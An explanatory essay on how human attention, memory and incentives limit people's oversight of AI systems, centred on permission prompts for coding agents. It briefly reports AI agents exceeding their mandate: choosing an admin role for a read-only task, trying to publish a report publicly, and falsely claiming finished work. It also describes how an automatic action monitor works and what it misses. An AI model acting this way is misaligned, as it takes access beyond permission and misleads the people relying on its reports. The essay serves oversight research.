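# How Human Cognitive Limits Affect the Understanding and Oversight of AI Systems

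## What overseeing an AI system asks of a person

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means monitoring it, judging what it produces, and stopping or correcting it when it goes wrong. The overseer may be a programmer, a doctor, a paid rater or a safety researcher. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act require oversight of high-risk systems, and companies that offer chatbots tell their users to check the answers. Whether oversight works depends partly on the system and the organisation around it. It also depends on how long the overseer can pay attention, how much they can hold in memory, how readily they accept a plausible answer, and whether they can tell when their own checking has failed.

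Coding agents clearly illustrate what oversight asks of a person. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools, with little human input between steps. A coding agent runs commands and edits files for a developer, and it often pauses to ask permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident in which someone at the company asked its coding agent, Claude Code, to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account, and an automated check caught the mismatch. If the request had gone to a person instead, that person would have had to notice the mismatch, perhaps after a long afternoon of similar prompts.

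That person has to notice that this prompt differs from the previous thirty, understand what the role permits, and judge that reading a bill doesn't require full control of an account. They then have to intervene by refusing and pointing the agent to a narrower role. Noticing the odd role name helps little if they don't know what the role grants.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the same work as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. In this account, the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer also needs the authority and skill to act, and there must be a workable action to take.

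Users often lack the information they need to judge an action from the start. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, the user had let actions run without approving each one, which some people do to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

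People often miss a danger even when it is clearly visible. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The testers may have been careless because they had no project of their own at stake, though they also knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic published the figure to support replacing manual approval with its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

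In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone is not very informative, since most requests are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which is more informative. Plans may be easier to judge because they are written in ordinary language, while a request to approve a command often interrupts other work. People may also disagree with plans more often than they have reason to refuse commands. The two rates are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

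Intervening also takes effort. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, most of them at Microsoft, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. One developer said that once an agent has gone off course, correcting it doesn't bring it back, so the only remedy is to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

### Four kinds of overseer

Users of agents can see plans, permission requests, logs and finished work. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. These practitioners based their understanding of the agent on what they could observe and review, but its decisions and use of data remained unclear to them. Users also don't look at everything they could. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed set limits beforehand, drafted plans with the agent and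 reviewed its output, but they rarely watched it work. A year later, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 57% said they did watch and step in when needed. The results may be compatible, since Dhanorkar's interviewees mostly gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly.

Wu and colleagues also found that developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not much more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a gap that could easily be chance. Reading the code afterwards cannot make up for this, because an agent that opens a file of passwords may leave no trace in the code. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) emphasise another difficulty in *AI Agents Push Humans Out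 of the Loop*, which is that the person who wants the task finished is also the safeguard. After many routine requests, users approve without reading, a habit known as approval fatigue.

A professional who receives AI advice typically sees little of the system but can examine the case directly. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist looks at a head scan on which software has highlighted suspect regions and estimated the probability of a haemorrhage. The software's workings may be opaque, but the radiologist can read the scan and form an opinion without the advice. An agent's user often has no such independent view of what the agent did.

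Paid raters usually have the narrowest view. They read a request and one or more answers from a model, then score the answers or pick the best. They seldom learn what happened when somebody acted on an answer. Their judgements still have wide influence, because developers train models towards the outputs that raters prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Laboratory evaluators can run the same system hundreds of times, keep full logs and repeat a test with one thing changed, so they can measure how often a fault occurs, which a single user can hardly know. But they see the system only in situations they have built, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions open to a flexible agent. Gaube and colleagues would therefore spread oversight over several layers, with some people correcting single outputs as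 they appear and others watching aggregate figures over days or weeks. A month's statistics may clearly show a slow rise in errors that no radiologist would notice case by case.

### Why advanced AI is hard to supervise

Older AI systems mostly produced one prediction or risk score at a time, and the overseer had to judge whether it was right. Mitchell and colleagues trace how this task has grown. A language model's report or program often has no single correct version to check it against. An agent also takes a long series of intermediate actions, faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after asking for a fix they had to review everything again, since the agent might have changed other things too.

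The failures are also unlike those of a human colleague. One developer described an agent that made an important technical decision, forgot it hours later and decided differently in another part of the project. The developer also described agents referring to program components that did not exist. At Anthropic, after an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Experienced reviewers know where junior or tired colleagues make mistakes and look there, but that knowledge helps little with a system that writes difficult code fluently and then does something no employee would consider.

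Asking the agent to account for its work is of limited help. In the survey, 41% of developers said agents often claimed to have finished while parts were missing or broken, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. These difficulties may explain why 63% of respondents rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, even though 83% said agents had reduced their workload.

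### Bounded rationality and the quick answer

No overseer could check everything, and a theory of good oversight has to start from that fact. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon made the general point in the 1950s, when economic theory assumed a decision-maker with full information and unlimited power to calculate. Simon wanted to replace this figure with one limited to the information and computing capacity that real organisms have, an idea he called bounded rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts that chess was one of his examples. Working the game out completely would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe, yet people still play it, some of them well. Simon proposed that people manage such problems by satisficing, which means going through the options until one is good enough and then stopping.

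Overseers also satisfice, settling for checks that seem good enough. If reading a permission request properly takes thirty seconds and an agent sends two hundred in a day, reading them all takes an hour and forty minutes. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues used quicker checks. They took a sensible plan as a sign that the agent had followed it, or treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.

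Simon's account concerns how much thinking a person can do. The dual-process account instead divides mental processes by kind, into fast, automatic ones (System 1) and slow, deliberate ones (System 2). *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced a three-question test of how readily people move from System 1 to System 2. In its best-known problem, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the person taking the test has to work out the price of the ball.

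If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, the ball costs five cents and the bat $1.05. Ten cents comes to mind first, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. This problem is one of three on a test taken by 3,428 people, most of them American undergraduates, of whom 33% got none right and 17% got all three. Arithmetic is not the obstacle, because people did far better on a similar problem about a banana and a bagel, whose less convenient prices bring no answer to mind, so they have to calculate.

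The most useful result for oversight is that people who got the bat-and-ball problem wrong thought it was easier than those who got it right. Those who answered ten cents estimated that 92% of others would solve it, while those who correctly answered five cents estimated 62%. The wrong answer did not feel difficult, so nothing prompted people to check it. A reviewer could accept a fluent, plausible but mistaken AI output for the same reason. Mitchell and colleagues argue that System 1 dominates routine approvals and that people do not easily switch to System 2 in the middle of a task. The evidence on how people oversee coding agents is still limited, because interviews about shortcuts cannot show which system someone was using when they clicked "approve".

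### What counts as a bias

Psychologists disagree about whether such shortcuts are mistakes. From the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky compared people's answers with the rules of logic and probability, and treated systematic departures as biases. In one of their problems, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run at night in a city where 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. Most people put the chance that the cab was Blue at about 80%, because they focus on the witness and neglect how rare Blue cabs are. In 100 such accidents, 15 would involve Blue cabs, and the witness would call 12 of those Blue. The other 85 would involve Green cabs, and the witness would call 17 of those Blue. So only 12 of the 29 "Blue" reports would be right, or 41%.

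Critics have questioned how the answers were marked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that the correct answer depends on a theory of how witnesses testify, which the problem does not supply. Participants may also have understood the question differently from the experimenters.

Gerd Gigerenzer, also a psychologist, takes the objection further. He argues that a rule of thumb is good or bad only relative to the environment where people use it, and that a simple rule can take less effort than a complicated one and also be more accurate. Tallying, for example, counts the cues for and against a prediction and weights them equally. On many data sets it has predicted new cases better than linear regression, particularly after learning from few examples, when regression tends to fit its weights to chance patterns in the sample. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's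 *Resource Bounded Agents* accordingly lists Gigerenzer with Simon among those who change the standard of rationality, and Kahneman and Tversky among those who describe people as failing to meet it. Kahneman and Tversky called their dispute with Gigerenzer merely terminological.

Approving by default is a reasonable habit when almost every request is harmless, but it becomes dangerous when a new model, a new task or an attacker makes harmful requests more common. In Gigerenzer's view, we should examine how well the habit fits the setting, and the remedy may be to change the setting instead of the person.

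If approving actions unread is a sensible way to save effort, people should do it least where errors would do the most harm. The survey by Wu and colleagues gives this prediction mixed support. Only 21% of developers often let agents read secrets or other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for access to the internet and outside services. But developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported more unreviewed approvals than others for six of seven action types. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This gap persisted after adjustment for how much and how long people had used agents. These are self-reports from a sample that does not represent all developers, and some of the safety-critical teams may have had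 other checks later in the process. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply save effort where it is safe to do so.

### Two tests of successful oversight

Whether or not a shortcut is sensible, it matters because of its effect on the result. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested physicians with a failing AI. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, they suggest two ways to define success. The person and the AI together might do better than the AI alone, which shows that the overseer adds something. Or they might do no worse than the person without help, which shows that the AI has not worsened the person's performance. An arrangement can pass either test and fail the other, as two invented cases show.

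| Correct out of 100 decisions | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Better than the AI alone? | No worse than the person alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AI | 70 | 90 | 82 | No | Yes |
| Weak AI | 80 | 60 | 72 | Yes | No |

With the strong AI, the overseer fixes 4 of its 10 errors but also overrules 12 of its 90 correct answers, which leaves 82 right. With the weak AI, the overseer fixes 15 of its 40 errors and overrules 3 of its 60 correct answers, which leaves 72 right. That is better than the weak AI's 60, but the person would have got 80 right working alone.

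Overseers find it harder to add anything as AI improves. Let *a* be the share of answers the AI gets right alone, *c* the share of its errors that the overseer corrects, and *s* the share of its correct answers that the overseer wrongly changes. Together they get *a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *sa* right, which is better than the AI alone only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *sa*. When the AI is right 90% of the time, *c* must be more than nine times *s*. When it is right 99% of the time, an overseer who wrongly changes one correct answer in a hundred has to correct 99% of the errors to match the AI alone. Signal detection theory covers this trade-off between missed errors and false alarms more fully.

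On average, published experiments look rather like the strong-AI row. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation (0.53), but fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Outperforming both is a stricter standard, called human-AI synergy in the same team's earlier meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). That analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI and found the same pattern. The effects varied widely, and the averages combine accuracy with speed and creative quality, in tasks that were often collaboration more than oversight. Only 171 of the 1,955 effects came with a measurement of the AI working alone, so for the rest we can't tell whether adding a person improved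 on the AI's own performance.

Counting correct answers also ignores how much harm each wrong answer does. Gaube and colleagues measure effective oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that measure, an overseer who blocks a dozen harmless commands but stops one that would have erased a company's customer database may be worth having, even if the agent alone would have been more accurate.

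## Attention and the detection of rare errors

To stop the one command that would erase a customer database, an overseer has to notice it among hundreds of harmless ones. Psychologists have studied this kind of task since the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators on anti-submarine patrol could keep a reliable watch. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, described a laboratory version in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). A pointer moved around a blank clock face in small steps, one per second, and the observer had to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. This happened twelve times in each half hour, among about 1,800 ordinary steps, and the session lasted two hours.

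The double jumps were easy to see for anyone paying attention, but observers missed about 16% of them in the first half hour and 26% in the second. The miss rate then rose only slightly, to 28% in the last half hour of the two-hour watch. Psychologists call this fall in detection during monitoring the vigilance decrement.

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among overlapping pictures of everyday objects, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. This increase in misses as targets become rarer is called the prevalence effect. When tools were rarest, people gave up on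 a picture in less time than it took them, on average, to find a tool that was there.

The effect also appears among experts doing their ordinary work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe inserted mammograms with known results into the normal workload of a breast-screening practice, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a set where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

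Some of these misses may be motor errors. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last answer, and the prevalence effect disappeared. Participants had apparently seen many of the rare targets but had already pressed the usual key. Wolfe's group later found that letting people correct their answers did not remove the effect in harder searches. A user approving an AI agent's commands may likewise click "approve" out of habit and regret it a second later, when the command has already run, or may never have read the command at all.

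### Sensitivity and criterion

An overseer may catch few errors because they are bad at telling errors from correct work, or because they can tell them apart but require a lot of evidence before objecting. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, partly for radar, distinguishes these two causes.

Suppose each item gives the overseer an impression of how wrong it looks, expressed as a number. For correct items, these numbers follow a bell curve centered on 0. For errors, the curve is centered on a higher value, *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"), which measures the overseer's sensitivity. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. At *d′* = 0, errors look exactly like correct work, and at *d′* = 4, the two curves hardly overlap. Gaube and colleagues list two separate conditions for catching errors, how detectable the errors are and how capable the overseer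 is, and *d′* combines them.

Because the curves overlap, the overseer also needs a criterion, a level above which they report an error. Lowering it catches more errors and raises more false alarms. The best place for it depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an impression would be if the item were an error than if it were correct. An ideal observer reports an error when this ratio exceeds

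*β* = (share of correct items ÷ share of errors) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

The first bracket is the odds against an error, and the second is the ratio of payoffs. If the bell curves have equal width, the criterion sits at *d′*/2 + ln *β*/*d′*, and the observer catches a share Φ(*d′*/2 − ln *β*/*d′*) of the errors. Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

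An observer with *d′* = 2 who weighs misses and false alarms equally will catch 84% of bad items if half of all items are bad, since *β* is 1, its logarithm is 0, and Φ(1) is 0.84. If one item in a hundred is bad, *β* is 99. Its logarithm is about 4.6, which divided by *d′* is 2.3, so the observer catches Φ(1 − 2.3), or about 10%. If, at that same error rate, the observer weighs a miss 99 times as heavily as a false alarm, *β* returns to 1 and the catch rate to 84%.

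| Bad items | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | *β* | Errors caught | Correct items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 99 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 1 | 84% | 16% |

The observer who catches only 10% of errors sees and concentrates as well as the others. Among 10,000 items with 100 errors, this observer misses 90 and wrongly flags about 5, for a total of 95 mistakes. Someone using the lower criterion would miss only 16 errors but wrongly flag about 1,570 correct items. The stricter criterion is therefore better if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, but if a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false flag, it does nearly three times as much total harm as the lower criterion.

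Greater sensitivity helps a great deal when errors are rare. If one item in a hundred is bad, and misses and false alarms are equally bad, raising *d′* from 2 to 3 increases the share of errors an ideal reviewer would catch from 10% to 49%.

To find out why observers miss rare targets, an experimenter needs to count false alarms as well as misses. If hits and false alarms both fall, observers have probably raised their criterion, which is the amount of evidence they need before reporting a target. If only hits fall, they have become worse at telling targets from other items. Wolfe and colleagues applied this test to searches of simulated luggage X-rays in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007) and found that rarity mainly shifted the criterion. Most of their attempts to get people to lower it failed, so people can't simply reverse the shift when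 asked.

The vigilance decrement can reflect a loss of sensitivity or a shift in the criterion. Raja Parasuraman's *Memory Load and Event Rate Control Sensitivity Decrements in Sustained Attention* (1979) found that sensitivity fell over a session when items came quickly and observers had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In easier conditions, the change was mostly in the criterion. Checking an agent's commands looks closer to the harder case because the user has to compare each command with what they remember of the task, though commands usually arrive more slowly than items in these experiments. Mitchell and colleagues add that people lose track of what a system is doing when it seldom needs them. That would also lower sensitivity, because a command is harder to judge when the user no longer knows what led to it.

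### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic applied the same kind of test to AI agents in a study of August 2026. Paid testers saw one dangerous command partway through each session, without knowing what behaviour was being studied. Only the text of the prompt was changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Of the testers, 13.6% refused the command, while the company's automatic check blocked 89% of dangerous commands.

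As the first section reported, 13.6% of the testers (143 people) refused the command, while the company's automatic check blocked 89% of the same 1,053 commands (937). The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused only 6 that the check would have let through. Adding the testers' refusals to the check would therefore have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

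Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic found no such fall in the automatic check, which suggests that the late commands were not harder to recognise. The testers' rate fell by about as many percentage points as that of Mackworth's observers, but the fall was more than two thirds of the testers' initial 17% and only a seventh of the observers' initial 84%.

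Approval fatigue is the natural explanation and may well be right. But the study cannot show this unless the number of prompts before the dangerous one was random, and Anthropic did not report how it chose that number. If it depended on how the session went, the people who reached 50 prompts may already have differed from the rest. For example, someone who clicks through prompts without reading them reaches the fiftieth sooner.

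Even when the dangerous prompt's position is random, a decline in detection need not mean that the tester is tired. A run of harmless prompts also gives the tester reason to expect that the next one will be harmless. Suppose a tester starts with no idea how common dangerous prompts are and updates by Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a rate from a few cases. After 5 harmless prompts, the tester puts the chance that the next is dangerous at 1 in 7, and after 50, at 1 in 52. If the tester stays equally alert (*d′* = 2 throughout) and misses and false alarms are equally bad, the ideal catch rate still falls from 54% to 17%.

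The share of harmless prompts that testers refused would help explain the low catch rate, but Anthropic did not publish it. If testers refused 3% of harmless prompts, a catch rate of 13.6% would imply a *d′* of about 0.8, which is poor. If they refused 0.1%, it would imply a *d′* of about 2, and the low catch rate would come from a very high criterion for refusing. A simpler explanation also fits, that testers read only about one prompt in seven and refused every dangerous command they read. This seems the most likely explanation, since the commands were clearly dangerous.

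The testers had no project of their own to lose, whereas a developer with a production database at stake has more reason to read the commands. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, and approving it wastes a working day while refusing a safe one wastes a minute, then an ideal observer with *d′* = 2 should catch about 74% of the dangerous commands. So 13.6% may be a sensible result for the testers, but it would be a bad one for a real user. We can't tell from the study how much better real users do.

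Records of actual use are only indirect evidence of how well reviewers catch rare errors, because even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all permission prompts. The 97% approval rate is slightly above the 93% that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported earlier. Developers probably refuse many prompts for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring another way of doing the job.

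Users' efforts to avoid prompts are better evidence that they find them tiresome. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point switched off all prompts or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. The 97% covers only the prompts that remain. A company that adds prompts to make its agent safer may therefore get less review if the extra interruptions lead more people to turn prompts off.

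### How the automatic check compares

The check that did much better is itself an AI model, and its design shows the choice of criterion. A quick first stage, instructed to lean towards blocking, looks at each action that the simpler rules have not already allowed. On Anthropic's own test data, it missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and flagged 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second stage reasons about whatever the first stage flagged, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted more misses because an agent that stops at one harmless action in twelve would be tiresome to use.

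The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get an action approved. When the model blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user decides instead.

The 17% comes from only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, so the true figure could be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a piece of work has not agreed to have its history overwritten. Users know what they meant, so a user who reads the prompt has an advantage in judging this. Anthropic wrote that the change is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action,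 and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

Anthropic sells the product it was testing, so outside evidence is valuable. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the check with invented dangerous actions. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the share of these actions it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This result is consistent with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users had chosen their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and another AI model graded the harm.

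The case for using the automatic check instead of routine clicking is strong when the danger is clear from the command itself. The testers had little at stake, but that doesn't obviously explain all of a gap as large as 75 percentage points, and fatigue doesn't affect the check. There is much less evidence that the check is better when the danger depends on what the user intended.

### Attention as something people buy

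Basic signal detection theory treats sensitivity as fixed, but a user can raise it by taking the time to read a command slowly or look up an unfamiliar option. In *Implications of Rational Inattention* (2003), the economist Christopher Sims developed a theory in which people have a limited capacity to take in information and choose what to use it on. In later versions of the theory, attention has no fixed limit but takes effort, and people stop when a little more would not be worth the effort.

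Let *p* be the chance that the command in a permission prompt is dangerous, *q* the chance that reading it properly reveals the danger, *L* the loss if a dangerous command runs, measured in working time, and *c* the time reading takes. Reading is worthwhile if *pqL* is greater than *c*. If reading takes 30 seconds and reveals 84% of dangers, and one command in a thousand is dangerous, reading is worthwhile only if the loss would exceed about ten hours of work. If one in ten thousand is dangerous, the loss would have to exceed about a hundred hours.

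This complicates the distinction between failing attention and a sensible criterion. A person who stops reading becomes less sensitive to errors, and an experimenter would measure a lower *d′*, but the person may have had good reasons to stop. Calling it a failure requires knowing how much harm the errors do and who bears it. Developers who approve an agent's commands without reading them save their own time, but their employer or its customers may bear any loss.

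Employers can try to correct this by paying for good checking. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, argue that good checking becomes more expensive as AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026) restate and extend the argument in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. An AI system gives a wrong answer with probability *p*. A worker reviews the answer with effort *e*, which the employer cannot see. This effort costs the worker *c*(*e*) and catches an error with probability *q*(*e*). The final answer is wrong only if the AI errs and the worker misses the error, so accuracy is 1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)).

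Suppose the worker earns *R* for each correct answer. A worker who passes on the AI's answer without checking it earns *R*(1 − *p*) on average. Checking adds only *R* × *p* × *q*(*e*), because it makes a difference only when the AI is wrong. A self-interested worker puts in more effort until the extra pay only just covers the extra trouble, which happens where *Rpq*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*), with primes marking rates of change. To keep effort at a given level as *p* falls, *R* has to grow in proportion to 1/*p*.

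Yin and colleagues give a simple example in which a worker who puts in effort *e* catches an AI error with probability *q*(*e*) = *e*, at a cost of *c*(*e*) = *e*²/2. An employer who wants the worker to catch 80% of errors must pay 0.8/*p* for each correct answer, where *p* is the AI's error rate. That is 8 when the AI errs one time in ten, 80 when it errs one time in a hundred, and 800 when it errs one time in a thousand. The worker's effort costs 0.32 in every case. Almost all the money rewards the worker for answers the AI would have got right anyway.

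Meanwhile, the employer gets less for the money, because there are fewer errors to catch. In this example, paying for checking is better than using the AI alone only if an error costs more than about 100 when the AI errs once in ten cases, 10,000 when it errs once in a hundred, and a million when it errs once in a thousand. Each tenfold drop in the error rate raises this threshold a hundredfold.

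Yin and colleagues prove that under any pay rule based only on the accuracy of the answers, however elaborate, the pay needed to sustain effort grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, although it may grow more slowly than 1/*p*. The proof also covers random spot checks, because the answer the employer checks is almost certainly right too. Planting test errors avoids this problem, because the chance of meeting an error no longer depends on how good the AI is.

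The proof in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* assumes that workers care only about money and effort, know exactly how often the AI errs, and never lose money on a task. Real overseers can lose a job or a licence, and many care about doing the work well. A large enough penalty could also sustain effort without high average pay, but the penalty for one missed error would have to grow as errors became rarer. The paper claims that professional norms alone won't keep people attentive, but this is an assumption of its model rather than a result.

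In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations that some of them received. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort, followed its recommendations more automatically, and were less accurate than those with the worse AI. The effect came mainly from more experienced recruiters. Because Dell'Acqua assigned the AIs at random, their quality probably caused these differences, though 44 résumés are far fewer than the decisions a recruiter makes in a year.

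*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that bonuses which adjusted to the situation improved the joint performance of people and AI. However, they also made the work more mentally demanding, so people completed fewer tasks. The bonuses sometimes led people to rely less on an AI that clearly outperformed them.

Inattention doesn't explain every disappointing result, either. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of professional radiologists by Alex Moehring and colleagues. The radiologists did no better on average with an AI tool than without it, although the tool alone outperformed about three quarters of them. They noticed its predictions and changed their assessments, but gave the predictions too little weight, so it isn't clear that paying them to look harder would have helped.

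Where attention is the problem, an employer can also make checking easier, for example with a better review screen, or direct it to the items most likely to be wrong. Bastani and Cachon's work implies that it is better for AI to be reliably good at some tasks and predictably weak at others than to fail rarely and at random. Signal detection theory shows how much this could matter. Suppose one item in a hundred is bad, but the overseer knows beforehand that all the bad ones are in a particular tenth of the items. Within that tenth, one item in ten is bad. An ideal observer with *d′* = 2 who weighs misses and false alarms equally would then catch 46% of all errors by checking only that tenth, compared with 10% if the errors could be anywhere.

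All these calculations depend on the overseer knowing roughly how often the AI fails. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker who divides limited time among projects. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, it is efficient to spend less effort on each project as the AI improves, because the time saved goes into completing more projects. If the worker overrates the AI, effort falls too far, and over some range a better AI makes the joint results worse. Underrating the AI is less harmful because results still improve as it does, but more slowly.

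An otherwise ideal observer who underestimates how common errors are can miss more of them. Suppose *d′* = 2, misses and false alarms are weighted equally, and one item in a hundred is bad. An observer who believes the rate is one in a thousand will catch less than 1% of the errors, compared with 10% for one who knows the true rate. Observers can't use errors that nobody catches to correct their estimate. They can learn from a visible failure, but the alertness that follows it tends to be short-lived.

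## Working memory, expertise and the volume of AI work

An overseer who reads an agent's every request still has to compare each one with the task, the plan and what the agent has already done. This comparison relies on working memory, the small store that holds the information a person is using at the moment. George Miller gave the best-known estimate of its size in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). People who hear a list of digits or words once can usually repeat about seven of them. Miller also pointed out that what counts as one item depends on what a person knows. The letters F, B, I, C, I and A take up six places for someone who sees no pattern in them, but only two for someone who recognises the FBI and the CIA. Miller called such learned groups chunks.

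Seven was an overestimate, because people in these tests could silently repeat the items and group them. In *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001), Nelson Cowan reviewed experiments that prevented this and put the limit at about four chunks. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, applies the figure to doctors, who can weigh only a few competing explanations at once when time is short. Some psychologists doubt that memory has a fixed number of places. They think people divide a limited resource among all the items they are holding in mind, so they remember each one less precisely as the number grows. On either account, someone keeping track of eight unfamiliar things will forget some of them or remember them less precisely.

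Experts seem to escape the limits of working memory. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a good club player and a beginner a position from the middle of a real game for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. The master placed about 16 of the roughly 25 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, all three placed only a few correctly. The master's advantage was therefore specific to realistic positions. Years of play had taught the master to see familiar groups of pieces, such as a king protected by its pawns, and to remember each group as one chunk.

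The experiment had only three players, and the master recalled more chunks than the beginner, not just larger ones, which a fixed capacity doesn't predict. Fernand Gobet and Simon later found that masters have a small advantage even on random boards, probably because a few familiar groups turn up by chance. But the main result has held up well, and it also applies to programmers. Katherine McKeithen and colleagues found in 1981 that experienced programmers remembered much more of a real program than beginners did, but hardly more when its lines were shuffled. In 1984, Elliot Soloway and Kate Ehrlich found that experts lost most of their advantage in understanding code when a program broke the usual conventions. An experienced reviewer may therefore lose much of this advantage when an agent solves a problem in an unusual way.

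### What a reviewer has to keep in mind

Mitchell and colleagues point out that each time an agent asks for a decision, the user has to keep track of the agent's goal, its planned steps, its current state, its earlier actions and any harm the next step might cause. Even a tiny change to a program can require all of this.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to speed up the account page of an online shop. The agent changes one line in the function that looks up a customer's store credit, so that the function reuses each result for ten minutes instead of querying the database every time.

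| What the reviewer needs to know | In this example |
|---|---|
| The goal | The account page should load faster |
| The plan | Save the results of slow lookups and reuse them |
| The change | The credit figure may be up to ten minutes old |
| The current state | Spending credit does not update the saved figure |
| Past actions | An hour ago, the agent made the checkout use the same function |
| Side effects | A customer can spend the same credit several times |

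The first five rows already make up more than four chunks, and the reviewer has to combine three of them to work out the sixth. An experienced programmer can hold the same information in fewer chunks. Saved figures that go out of date are a familiar problem, so the programmer treats the change and the missing update as a single chunk, and also thinks to ask what else uses the figure. Expertise helps less with facts that are new in every session, such as this agent having altered the checkout an hour ago, because the programmer can't have learned them from earlier work.

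The reviewer doesn't have to remember everything, because a search would list every part of the program that uses the function, and notes or a good display can keep track of the rest. But people only look things up when they suspect there is something to find. The changed line looks harmless, so the reviewer may not search.

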